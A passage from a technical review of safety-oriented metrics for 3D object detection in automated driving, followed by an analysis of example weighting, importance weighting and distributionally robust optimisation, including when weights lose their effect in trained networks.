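Liao and colleagues tested whether this predicts accidents by simulating a car that parks itself while a pedestrian crosses its path. The car braked fully whenever its detector reported an object within braking range. They ran 100 simulations with each detector, varying the pedestrian, the timing and the light, and compared the collision rates with the scores.

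| Score | Correlation with collision rate (absolute value) |
|---|---|
| mAP | 0.699 |
| NDS | 0.806 |
| mAUSC | 0.814 |
| NDS-USC | 0.925 |

These correlations come from only twelve camera-based detectors. Two were existing models, and the other ten were fine-tuned versions of one of them, PGD. If the twelve were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.75 to 0.98 for NDS-USC and from 0.21 to 0.91 for mAP. Because ten are versions of the same model, the real uncertainty is larger. The ranking of the metrics is plausible, and Liao and colleagues cite another validation study that also found that NDS predicted driving performance well. But the experiment covers one slow manoeuvre with one simple braking rule, so it can't show that NDS-USC would predict collisions on a highway.

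*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applied the scores to nine detectors on nuScenes. PGD, which uses cameras, and BEVFusion, which combines cameras with lidar, did well on mAP and NDS but looked weaker on mAUSC. The large gap between camera-based and lidar-based detectors also narrowed. In the earlier work, PGD had a higher mAP and NDS than its predecessor FCOS3D but a lower mAUSC for objects within 10 metres, so a developer's choice between the two would depend on the score used.

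Some of this change arises because USC tolerates boxes that are too large or too near, and camera-based detectors often misjudge distance. Such boxes are safer than ones that are too small or too far away, but they can still make a car brake for a gap that it could have driven through. USC distinguishes dangerous from harmless ways of misplacing a box, but it gives every object the same importance, whether or not the object is in the car's way.

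In the same work, Liao and colleagues used a correlation to estimate how many collisions a year roadside sensors would prevent at an intersection where automated cars already share the road with human drivers. They assumed a correlation of −0.8 between collisions and a related detection score, along with typical amounts of variation in both. For the score's measured improvement of 7.5 points, their formula predicts a reduction of 1.2 × √μ, where μ is the yearly number of collisions without the sensors. With 5.48 collisions a year, this leaves 2.67. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate relies on strong assumptions. The linear formula is one of them, because at a safer intersection with one collision a year, it would leave an impossible −0.2.

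### The same misses under two collision tests

Kaul and colleagues measure errors by the braking they require or cause. For a missed object, they take the hardest braking the car would have needed at any moment while the detector was missing it. For a false detection, they multiply the average unnecessary braking by its duration, which gives the loss of speed. They rate a miss as critical if the braking needed is at least 4 m/s², and a false detection as critical if the loss of speed is at least 2.5 m/s.

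They tested three combinations of detector and tracker on nuScenes and Argoverse 2. Between 65 and 93 per cent of the errors fell below the criticality thresholds. The results for cars on nuScenes show how much leaving out these errors can change a comparison. Each error in the table is a whole track, meaning one object followed over time.

| | AB3DMOT | CenterPoint | BEVFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
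| False detections | 36,239 | 40,172 | 3,440 |
| Total unnecessary loss of speed (m/s) | 60,242 | 39,955 | 4,723 |
| Missed cars | 3,252 | 3,554 | 3,865 |
| Missed cars rated critical | 696 | 764 | 919 |

CenterPoint reported more non-existent cars than AB3DMOT, but these false detections would have caused a third less unnecessary braking because they disappeared sooner. On Argoverse 2, the order of the two was reversed. BEVFusion produced by far the fewest false detections but missed the most cars, including the most that counted as critical. Part of this may be due to the test settings, because Kaul and colleagues used a confidence threshold of 0.1 for all three detectors, although a score of 0.1 doesn't mean the same thing for each.

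The high numbers of critical misses probably overstate the danger, because about 90 per cent of the missed cars rated critical on nuScenes were outside the vehicle's path, at a median distance of more than 20 metres to the side. The braking formula can rate such cars as critical because it includes only the distance ahead and the speeds. An oncoming car on the far side of the road, for example, has a high closing speed, so the formula gives a high required braking rate even though the two cars will pass each other safely.

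A separate collision test, which Kaul and colleagues call a gate, is supposed to filter out such cases. Their main one uses reachable sets and looks five seconds ahead. It allows each vehicle a sideways acceleration of up to 2 m/s², so after t seconds the set extends to either side by half the vehicle's width plus

½ × 2 × t²

The test allows for each vehicle moving about 26 metres sideways in five seconds, so two vehicles that are level with each other can be 50 metres apart and still count as a possible collision. It does not account for lanes or kerbs, and it counted 98 per cent of all missed objects as possible collisions.

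The alternative test predicts a single path for each vehicle from its current motion and checks whether the two boxes would touch. It kept only 2 per cent of the misses. With the same detectors, recordings and braking formula, the number of misses rated critical or worse across the three systems fell from 2,946 to 47.

Neither figure is the true number of dangerous misses. The reachable-set test counts cars that could hit the vehicle only by swerving across several lanes. The single-path test leaves out anyone about to change course, such as a driver preparing to pull out. A better test would need a map and, preferably, an estimate of how likely each manoeuvre is, but these would add new assumptions.

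The choice of test also affects whether the new measure adds anything to older ones. The correlation between peak braking demand and a standard measure of required deceleration was 0.30 with reachable sets and 0.68 with single paths. The lower figure suggests that, with reachable sets, the two measures rank misses very differently.

In one nuScenes scene, BEVFusion missed three vehicles, at least two of which reached the maximum braking demand of 10 m/s². One of the three was directly ahead in the same lane and remained undetected for 38 frames. The other two were on the opposite side of the road. Kaul and colleagues also calculate how hard the car would have to steer to avoid each object. For the vehicle ahead, a gentle lane change at about 0.5 m/s² would have been enough. Whether that miss was an emergency therefore depends on whether the next lane was free, which neither the braking nor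 the steering figure takes into account.

The rule for matching predicted boxes to real objects also affects which errors count as dangerous. Kaul and colleagues count an object as missed if no predicted box has its centre within two metres of the object's centre. A box that is 2.1 metres off can therefore count as a "critical miss", even though a planner would have received an obstacle in roughly the right place and could have avoided it.

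Any estimate of how dangerous an error is depends on assumptions about motion, braking and matching. Kaul and colleagues recommend their scores for finding errors that deserve a closer look, but say the scores are unsuitable for safety certification. A developer comparing detectors should at least check whether they rank the same under a different collision test.

### Adding injury and pedestrian behaviour

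The braking demand is the same whether the missed object is a truck or a child. EPSM, the metric from Gamerdinger et al. (2025), accounts for severity by multiplying each object's criticality by the expected harm of a collision. It also evaluates lane detection, because a lane error can turn an otherwise harmless miss into a collision. It counts the worst object 16 times and the next worst four times to keep many easy detections from hiding one bad miss.

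In one simulated scene, a car approaches an intersection and its detector misses a vehicle coming from the left. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93 up to the collision, while EPSM's score for object detection falls from 0.74 to 0.04. The example shows that EPSM works as intended, but its developers chose scenes that end in crashes and used statistical models of sensors instead of real detectors. They did not test whether a better EPSM score leads to fewer collisions.

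EPSM's severity score has its own assumptions. For pedestrians, it uses a statistical model of real accidents that depends on the car's speed and the person's age. At 50 km/h, the model gives a 40-year-old about a 5 per cent chance of being killed and an 80-year-old about 29 per cent. EPSM converts such probabilities into a severity between 0 and 1, which is 0.64 for the 40-year-old and 0.74 for the 80-year-old. The older person's risk of death is about six times as high, but the severity is only about a sixth higher. Another conversion could be just as defensible and would rank some errors differently.

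The usual measures of criticality, which researchers developed mainly for encounters between vehicles, also miss many critical pedestrians. Gamerdinger and colleagues (2026) labelled 5.5 million objects in 161,744 frames of simulated traffic as critical or not, and tested existing measures against the labels. Time to collision (TTC) was almost always right when it rated a pedestrian as critical, but it identified only 3 per cent of the critical ones. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for safe distances, identified 28 per cent. The researchers' own measure, which allows for people on foot stopping or turning at any moment, identified 45 per cent with few false alarms.

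These percentages depend heavily on the labels. Gamerdinger and colleagues note that criticality has no standard definition, so they constructed one, partly from existing measures, including TTC and the safe-distance rules, and partly from the areas that road users could reach. Their new measure also uses reachable areas, which gives it an advantage. A random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, matched the labels far better than any of the hand-made measures, with precision and recall above 0.9 over all types of road user. But the researchers trained it on labels made in the same way and set its decision threshold on the test data. Its success shows that software can reproduce their definition of criticality, but the labels can't show whether that definition picks out the pedestrians whom a car would actually hit.

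## When does giving examples unequal weight change what a model learns?

Once developers have estimated how dangerous each error would be, they can use these estimates as weights in the training loss to try to bring learning risk closer to safety risk. Under some conditions, however, a weight of 100 makes no lasting difference to the trained network, and in others a team can get the same result without retraining anything.

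### Weighting and resampling

Weighted ERM gives each training example its own weight w:

R_w(h) = (1/m) × [w₁L(h(x₁), y₁) + … + wₘL(h(xₘ), yₘ)]

Ordinary ERM gives every example a weight of 1. If the pedestrian in the car's lane has a weight of 10 and the one behind the fence has a weight of 1, reducing the loss on the first lowers the total loss ten times as much as the same reduction on the second.

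A team can also leave the loss alone and show the network some examples more often. If the training software draws example i with probability wᵢ/Σw, the expected loss of one draw is

Σ wᵢL(h(xᵢ), yᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

This is the weighted risk divided by the average weight, so the same model minimises both. The "adjusted exposure" of Abrecht and colleagues relies on this equivalence.

Weighting and resampling affect training differently. In the earlier example, a rare scene turns up in one training step out of 6,250. If it has a weight of 50, it moves the parameters 50 times as far as usual in that step. If the software instead draws the scene 50 times as often, the scene turns up about once in 125 steps and has an ordinary effect each time, which usually makes training steadier. But resampling repeats the whole image. If a scene with one pedestrian in the lane also contains 20 parked cars, the cars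 gain influence too, whereas a weight can apply to the pedestrian's box alone.

### When the best answer stays the same

Suppose that the weight depends only on the input x. The weighted learning risk is then an average, over all inputs, of

w(x) × E[L(h(x), Y) | X = x]

The second factor is the expected loss of giving the answer h(x) to that input. If the model can represent any function, it can give the best answer to each input separately. Multiplying the expected loss by a positive number doesn't change which answer makes it smallest, so the best predictor is the same for all positive weights. If an input has zero weight, every answer to it gives the same weighted loss.

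Suppose that 30 per cent of a set of identical-looking dark shapes are pedestrians. The network minimises its average cross-entropy on them by giving "pedestrian" a probability of 0.3. Giving all of these examples a weight of 100 multiplies the expected loss of every possible prediction by 100, so 0.3 is still the best prediction.

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, credit Shimodaira with warning in 2000 that weights may have no effect if the model is well specified, meaning that it can represent the true relationship. For such a model, the ordinary unweighted estimate is the best available, given enough data.

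Weights matter if the model is too simple to fit all the examples. The simplest model gives the same answer, a constant, to every input. Suppose that 95 of 100 training examples come from one kind of scene, where the correct answer is 0, and five from another, where it is 1. The constant with the lowest squared error is the average, 0.05. If each of the five examples gets a weight of 19, together they count as much as the other 95, and the best constant is 0.5. No constant is correct for both kinds of scene, so the weights determine how large the error is on each. A model that could tell the two kinds apart would answer 0 and 1 whatever the weights.

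Regularisation can have a similar effect when data are scarce. Suppose that one parameter θ controls the answer for a rare kind of scene, that the right value is 1, and that the sample contains only one such scene, with weight w. With a penalty of μθ², the training loss is

w(θ − 1)² + μθ²

which is lowest at θ = w/(w + μ). If μ is 1, raising the weight from 1 to 99 moves θ from 0.5 to 0.99. If μ is 0.001, θ is already 0.999 at a weight of 1, and there is almost nothing left for the weight to change.

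### Misses and false alarms

Weights that depend on the label do change the best answer, even for a perfectly flexible model. If a team multiplies the loss by w wherever there is a pedestrian, the best output for an input with a true probability of p is

q = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

With a weight of 9, the network should give the dark shape a score of 0.79 instead of 0.3, so the score is no longer the probability that a pedestrian is there.

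If the purpose is only to make misses count more than false alarms, the team can leave the loss alone and change the threshold. Suppose that a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm. Reacting to a shape has an expected cost of 1 − p, and ignoring it has an expected cost of 99p. The car should therefore react whenever p exceeds

1 / (1 + 99) = 0.01

The team can set this threshold after training, and the car's software can vary it with speed, which a fixed training weight doesn't allow. Training with a weight of 99 would ideally lead to the same decisions, because q is 0.5 exactly when p is 0.01. A team that used both the weight and the low threshold would account twice for the harm of missing a pedestrian, and the car would brake for shapes with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being one.

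The calculation requires a calibrated score, which means that about one in 100 of the shapes with a score of 0.01 is a pedestrian. This is hard to check for small scores, since it takes thousands of shapes to find a few dozen pedestrians. Moving the threshold also can't change the order of the scores. If the network gives a person in a wheelchair a lower score than most lamp posts, any threshold low enough to detect the person also accepts those lamp posts, so the network itself has to change.

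### Correcting for a known shift

Importance weighting uses weights to correct for a difference between the distribution of the training data, f, and that of the conditions of use, g. Each example gets the weight g(x, y)/f(x, y). The weighted average loss over the training distribution is then

∫∫ (g/f) × L × f dy dx = ∫∫ L × g dy dx

which is the learning risk in the conditions of use. Vogel, Achab and colleagues (2020), in *Weighted Empirical Risk Minimization*, point out that the formula can look the same as one that trades misses against false alarms, although the purpose is different.

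If 5 per cent of the recordings show rain but 20 per cent of the driving will be in rain, rainy examples get a weight of 4 and dry ones a weight of 0.84. This weighting is correct only if rainy scenes in the recordings resemble rainy scenes on the road. The method also needs at least some examples of everything the car will meet, because weighting cannot make up for conditions that were never recorded, such as snow.

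Unequal weights make the estimate less certain. If the examples are independent and their losses have the same variance σ², the weighted average has a variance of σ² × Σw²/(Σw)². An unweighted average of n losses has a variance of σ²/n, so the weighted sample is worth

(Σw)² / Σw²

equally weighted examples. This is the effective sample size. In the rain example, 1,000 frames count as about 680. If 980 of the 1,000 examples have a weight of 1 and 20 have a weight of 50, the effective sample size is

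1,980² / 50,980 ≈ 77

The 20 heavy examples carry half of the total weight, so the result depends mostly on them. The effective sample size is only 77, and for one fixed model, Hoeffding's inequality determines the error rate to within 15.5 percentage points, compared with 4.3 under equal weights. If several of the 20 came from the same clip, the effective sample size would be even lower.

Unequal weights also loosen bounds for models chosen by training. Vogel and colleagues' bound grows in proportion to the largest weight, so making that weight ten times as large can require 100 times as many examples for the same guarantee. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, derive a bound for neural networks with a term proportional to √(D + 1)/√n, where D is the chi-squared divergence, a measure of how far the two distributions differ. With exact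 importance weights, this factor is approximately one divided by the square root of the effective sample size.

### Why weights can fade during training

Until 2018, developers routinely used such weights with deep networks, with little evidence of what the weights did. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs in 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test pictures the networks labelled as dogs. After 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data), the weights had no clear effect on the labels for most of the ratios.

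The networks had also come to classify individual pictures similarly. For the average test picture, 82 per cent of the differently weighted networks gave the same answer, compared with 78 per cent of networks that differed only in their random seed. Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over nine seeds for each weighting, which raises the first figure. Still, a weight of 256 seems to have affected the answers no more than a change of seed did.

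A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that there are two training examples on a line, a background region at position 0 and a pedestrian at position 1. The classifier has a boundary at position t and a steepness c, and its score for position x is c(x − t). If both examples are on the right side of the boundary, cross-entropy is close to an exponential function of the score, and the total loss with weight w on the pedestrian is about

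exp(−ct) + w × exp(−c(1 − t))

For a given steepness, this is lowest at t = ½ − ln(w)/(2c).

| Steepness c | Best boundary with equal weights | Best boundary with weight 256 on the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.497 |

The loss never reaches zero, so training can always reduce it by making the classifier steeper. As the steepness c grows, the effect of the weight disappears and the boundary approaches the midpoint. The midpoint is the maximum-margin solution, the boundary farthest from the nearest examples on either side.

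Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent tends to this solution for linear classifiers that can separate the training classes perfectly. Wang and colleagues explain why weights can't alter it. Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and extra copies of a point don't move the boundary farthest from all the points. But convergence is extremely slow. The remaining distance shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, where t is now the number of training steps, so squaring the number of steps only halves the distance.

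Xu and colleagues extended the theory to weighted training, showing that weights affect how fast a linear classifier approaches the maximum-margin solution but not the solution itself. If the classifier can't separate some of the data, the weights still influence its predictions on that data. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) covered weights that change during training, including those chosen by an adversary. They argued that, for squared error, each step of gradient descent adds some combination of the training inputs to the parameters. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one total combination fits every label, so the weights can affect the path of training but not the final solution.

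Zhai and colleagues proved a similar result for very wide networks trained for a very long time. These networks behave almost like linear models, but ordinary networks may not. *Neural Networks of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) reached the same conclusion for a class of networks whose output quadruples when all their parameters double. But if several solutions have the same margin, the example weights may still influence which one training reaches.

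Weighting can help early in training because it lets a network learn rare classes sooner. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with only ten. With equal weights, the network learned to tell the two common digits apart by step 40, but the two rare ones only by step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class size, it had improved on all four by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, the time needed to tell two equally common classes apart is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples in each, so classes with a tenth of the data take about three times as long. Suitable weights remove this delay, but training eventually reaches the same result with or without them.

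### Ways to keep the effect

Stopping training early preserves some of the influence of the example weights, and many developers do this unintentionally. Byrd and Lipton found that the effect of extreme weights on BERT, a language model, took more than 100 epochs to stabilise, whereas developers typically fine-tuned it for three or four. But the strength of the weighting then depends on when training stops, and nobody has a principled rule for choosing both the weights and the stopping time.

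An L2 penalty, a form of weight decay, also restored some of the effect in their experiments, because it stops the classifier from getting steeper indefinitely. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. According to Zhai and colleagues' theory, a penalty works only if it is strong enough to make the network fit its training data noticeably worse, as in the example with θ. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication, found that an L2 penalty helped when two classes of images were balanced but not when they were imbalanced, which is when developers most often want to use weights.

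Wang and colleagues changed the loss instead. Their loss falls off as a power of the score for examples that the network already gets right, not exponentially. If the loss in the two-point example is one divided by the score, the best boundary is

t = 1 / (1 + √w)

which is 0.06 for a weight of 256, however steep the classifier becomes. In tests on cats and dogs with ten times as many cats, and on photographs of celebrities, this loss was up to 9 percentage points more accurate than weighted cross-entropy when networks fitted all their training data. The best weights were larger than the usual importance weights. Cross-entropy with early stopping also did well, so part of the advantage comes from comparing the losses where cross-entropy is at its weakest.

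Other methods require a larger margin for rare classes. Adding a constant to the score doesn't achieve this in the long run, because exp(−(s − a)) equals exp(a) × exp(−s), so the constant acts only as a weight. Multiplying the score by a different factor for each class does change the final boundary.

Undersampling, which discards examples from common classes, works for a different reason. Removing points can move the maximum-margin boundary, whereas copying them does not. Byrd and Lipton found that undersampling one class clearly changed the networks' predictions, and that weights meant to compensate for the imbalance didn't restore the balance. So in a network that fits all its training data, oversampling can lose its effect just as weighting does, while undersampling keeps its effect but wastes data.

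A further option is to retrain only the last layer, on images that the network has not yet seen. This layer is a simple linear classifier that often can't fit all the new examples, so weights keep their effect. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, worked out how large the weight should be to give both classes the same error rate. If the rare class has a share π and there are δ features per example, the weight is

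r + (r − 1) × δ / (2π − δ), where r = (1 − π)/π

The usual weight is r alone, the ratio of the class sizes. When the smaller class makes up 20 per cent of the data and there are five examples per feature, r is 4 but the formula gives 7. If δ is 2π or more, no finite weight makes the error rates equal. The table shows what the formulas predict for this case when the two classes are bell-shaped and their centres are four standard deviations apart.

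| Method | Errors on the rare class | Errors on the common class |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 9.4% | 1.7% |
| Weight of 7 on the rare class | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Undersampling the common class | 9.1% | 9.1% |

Here undersampling equalises the classes' error rates mostly by raising the rate for the common class. Weighting nearly halves the errors on the rare class but raises the overall error rate from 3.2 to 5.5 per cent, so a team that judged by average accuracy would reject it.

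Stromberg and colleagues also tested the formula on real photographs. With only 20 images for retraining, one or two of them from the rare class, the larger weight gave more balanced results than r, though the results were noisy. With 1,000 images of faces, neither weight was the best. The method depends on an estimate of how many features the network really uses, which was two or three in these tests.

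Someone has to choose the settings for all these remedies, usually with validation data from the rare group. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared several corrections for image classifiers when data were scarce. It found that having so few validation examples from minority groups made the choice of model and settings unreliable. Several methods also needed labels showing which group each image belonged to, and software that assigns these labels automatically performed poorly when the imbalance was severe.

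### What carries over to object detectors

The algebra of weighting, resampling and importance weights applies to any loss, including a detector's. The argument about thresholds applies to a detector's confidence scores if they are calibrated. The evidence that the effect of weighting fades is narrower, because Byrd and Lipton, Zhai and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues all experimented on classifiers that give one answer per input. The tests of last-layer retraining also used such classifiers.

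The effect of example weights probably fades less in detectors. Annotators don't place the edges of boxes consistently and distant objects are ambiguous, so a detector's training loss usually stays well above zero. Developers also tend to use weight decay and stop training long before the limit the theory describes. Many detectors use batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, and in Byrd and Lipton's tests the example weights still affected a ResNet with batch normalisation after 1,000 epochs. The effect vanished when they removed batch normalisation, and they could not explain why.

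Detectors also commonly weight examples by difficulty, regardless of their importance to safety. Most of the regions a detector examines are easy background, so focal loss, introduced in 2017 to address this problem, multiplies the cross-entropy by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability the detector assigns to the correct class. With γ = 2, the factor is 0.01 when p = 0.9 and 0.81 when p = 0.1. If p = 0.1 for both a pedestrian in the lane and one behind a fence, they get the same weight, even though missing the one in the lane is more dangerous.

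There is some direct evidence that class weights affect a fully trained detector. *A geometric and deep learning reproducible pipeline for monitoring floating anthropogenic debris* (2025) used cameras to find rubbish in rivers. Natural debris was the hardest class. The YOLOv11-m detector missed 52 per cent of it without class weights and 17 per cent with them. A smaller detector, YOLOv8-n, found 45 per cent without weights and 59 per cent with them. In both cases, false positives increased and the overall scores fell slightly. A lower confidence threshold for natural debris would also have produced more detections and more false positives, so these figures don't show that the detectors had become better at recognising it. To test that, a team would have to compare each weighted detector with an unweighted one whose threshold gives the same number of false positives.

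## Does training for the worst case solve the problem?

All the weights discussed so far depend on someone's estimate, either of how much harm an error does or of how often a situation will occur. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) doesn't require a single estimate. The developer chooses a set of distributions that the model might meet, and training looks for the model h whose loss is lowest under whichever distribution Q in the set is worst for it:

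min over h of [max over Q of E_Q[L(h(X), Y)]]

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the special case of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) in which the set of distributions contains only that of the training sample. The results of DRO depend heavily on which other distributions the developer includes in the set.

### Averaging the worst losses

Training can concentrate on bad cases by minimising the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst losses. Suppose a network has a loss of 0.1 on 90 of 100 training examples, a loss of 1 on nine and a loss of 10 on the last.

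| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Average of all 100 losses | 0.28 |
| Average of the worst ten (CVaR at 10 per cent) | 1.9 |
| Worst single loss | 10 |

Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, write CVaR as a form of DRO. If δ is the share of losses to average, CVaR is the largest possible value of

(1/N) × Σ wₙLₙ, where Σwₙ = N and 0 ≤ wₙ ≤ 1/δ

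When δ is 0.1, no example can have a weight above 10. Moving weight from a small loss to a larger one always raises the total, so the total is largest when the ten worst examples each have a weight of 10 and the other 90 have a weight of zero. The result is 10 × 19 / 100, or 1.9.

An example with a weight of 10 is ten times as common as it was in the sample. CVaR at 10 per cent is therefore the worst average loss under any distribution in which no example becomes more than ten times as common. If night scenes make up at least a tenth of the sample, one such distribution consists entirely of night scenes. The average training loss on any group at least that large can't exceed the CVaR, even if nobody has identified the group. If wheelchair users make up 0.5 per cent of pedestrians, the maximum weight would have to be 200 to guarantee the same for them.

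The drawback is that training uses less of the data. In the example, the effective sample size falls from 100 to 10. Wang, Faza and colleagues approximate CVaR by training only on the examples with the largest losses in each batch. They always keep at least half of each batch, because training on fewer examples can make the updates large and unstable.

### How group DRO shifts the weights

CVaR can give any single example more weight, whereas group DRO weights whole groups that the developer has defined, such as pedestrians by day, pedestrians at night and wheelchair users. Its uncertainty set contains every mixture of these groups. The loss under a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it is highest when the mixture consists entirely of the worst group. Group DRO therefore minimises the highest group loss.

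Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, introduced an algorithm that does this during ordinary training:

1. Give each group a weight, with all the weights adding up to 1.
2. Draw some training examples and compute the average loss for each group among them.
3. Multiply each group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a step size, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
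4. Adjust the network's parameters to reduce the losses, multiplying each example's loss by its group's weight.
5. Repeat from step 2.

The table shows two updates of the weights for three invented groups. The step size is 0.5 and, for simplicity, the losses stay the same.

| Group | Loss | Initial weight | After one update | After two updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians by day | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
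| Pedestrians at night | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Wheelchair users | 2.0 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.72 |

In real training, the extra weight would reduce the loss on wheelchair users. Once that loss fell below the loss on pedestrians at night, the night group would gain weight instead. The gradual updates matter because an earlier algorithm that picked the worst group at every step was sometimes unstable.

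Fixed weights can't always achieve the same result as DRO. Sagawa and colleagues prove that suitable fixed weights exist if the loss is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the parameters, but the loss of a neural network is not. They give an example with two data points in which DRO reaches a worst-case loss of 0.6, while any fixed weights lead to 1.0.

### Waterbirds and the need for regularisation

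To test group DRO, Sagawa and colleagues built a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. The network has to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so the background is a useful but unreliable clue. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The main measure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest of the network's accuracies on the four combinations of bird and background.

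The researchers fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks with ERM and with group DRO. All figures are percentages on test images.

| Training | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings, until the loss stops falling | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| L2 penalty 10,000 times the usual one | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| Early stopping | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |

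With the usual settings, both networks classified every training image correctly. All the group losses were then close to zero, so group DRO had almost nothing to correct, much as the effect of fixed example weights fades in networks that fit all their data. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, group DRO did not improve worst-group accuracy under these settings, and both methods scored 41.1 per cent.

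Strong regularisation stops the network from memorising the rare images. ERM then keeps the average loss low while leaving the rare group's loss high, which is why its worst-group accuracy drops to 21.3 per cent. Group DRO avoids this because it minimises the worst group's loss, but the smallest group's accuracy was still 15.4 percentage points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a tuned constant. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6 to 90.5 per cent but reduced average accuracy from 96.6 to 93.7 per cent.

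Much of the benefit is available without DRO, by sampling every group equally often. In a broader search for the best settings, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7 per cent with ERM, 88.0 with equal sampling and 91.4 with group DRO. On CelebA, the figures were 47.8, 83.3 and 88.9. Group DRO led equal sampling by only about two standard errors on Waterbirds and one and a half on CelebA. Its lead was much clearer in a test on pairs of sentences, where it beat ERM by 11 points and equal sampling did slightly worse than ERM.

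### A harder test in 2026

Delzer and Bender tested group DRO with far fewer rare examples. They used nine versions of five image datasets, each with a misleading clue. Eight of them had 800 training and 200 validation images, with only eight training and two validation images in each rare group. They first trained a ResNet-18 with ERM and then applied each correction method to that network.

Group DRO improved worst-group accuracy in eight of the nine versions, but by very different amounts. The table gives results for five of them, in per cent. It also includes counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD). In this method, software alters training images until the network's prediction changes, and a teacher supplies the correct labels for the altered images.

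| Task | Misleading clue | ERM | Group DRO | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background | 1.8 | 50.3 | 88.3 |
| Smiling or not | Strength of a watermark | 7.3 | 4.8 | 51.2 |
| Blond or not | Gender | 38.2 | 39.4 | 52.1 |
| Breast cancer in tissue | Colours typical of one hospital | 9.2 | 53.9 | 45.9 |
| Growth stage of ovarian follicles | Size of the follicle | 48.1 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

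CFKD had the highest accuracy averaged over the groups in six of the nine versions. But its teacher was a network trained on balanced data, so CFKD had information that group DRO lacked. In practice, a human expert would have to judge the altered images. The results may also understate how well group DRO works, because the ERM networks often fitted their training images perfectly before the correction started, which left only a weak signal to learn from.

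Individual results are unreliable because the researchers used the validation images to decide when to stop training, and a rare group with two such images can only have a validation accuracy of 0, 50 or 100 per cent. Luck almost certainly explains why, in the smiling task, group DRO did much better with group labels inferred by software (40.8 per cent) than with the correct ones (4.8 per cent), although only a fifth of the images that the software put in one rare group belonged there.

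### When DRO gives the same classifier as ERM

CVaR is more convenient than group DRO because it doesn't need group labels. But in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) argue that worst-case training without groups may achieve very little in classification.

CVaR can favour the more harmful detector when the loss counts every miss equally. In the earlier comparison, detector A misses 500 of 10,000 pedestrians and detector B misses 422, but B does more harm. If every miss has a loss of 1 and every detection a loss of 0, CVaR at 10 per cent multiplies each miss rate by ten, giving 50 per cent for A and 42.2 per cent for B, so B still scores better. CVaR can give missed pedestrians more weight than detected ones, but it treats all missed pedestrians alike. If near and far pedestrians are separate groups, the worst-group miss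 rate is 5 per cent for A and 15 per cent for B, so A scores better under group DRO.

Hu and colleagues consider the worst case over all distributions within a certain f-divergence of the training distribution. The f-divergences are a family of measures of how far two distributions differ, and include the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They prove that if each error counts as 1, the worst-case error rate ranks classifiers in the same order as the ordinary error rate, except that all classifiers with a worst-case rate of 100 per cent are tied.

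Networks are trained on smoother losses such as cross-entropy, so the researchers also examined these. If the model can represent any function and the training distribution is known exactly, DRO makes the same decisions as the most accurate classifier for that distribution, at least on inputs that have some weight in the worst case. ERM would find that classifier too. For two-class problems with limited data and a limited model, they show that a solution of DRO also solves ERM with a steeper loss, which penalises large errors more heavily. This classifier can differ from the one ordinary ERM finds, but it is not necessarily more robust, and it is more sensitive to outliers.

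The objection doesn't apply to regression, such as predicting the edges of a bounding box, if developers use the same loss for training and testing. It also doesn't apply if the weights can change only for whole groups, which is the remedy Hu and colleagues propose. They tested this remedy with linear models, including one that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

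| Training | Ordinary error rate | Error rate after the worst shift between high and low earners |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 15.3% | 30.4% |
| DRO without groups | 15.4% | 30.4% |
| DRO with groups | 18.7% | 19.1% |

Here DRO without groups performed almost the same as ERM. On a dataset of satellite images it did worse than ERM by both measures, and outliers may be the reason.

### Wrong labels and harmless errors

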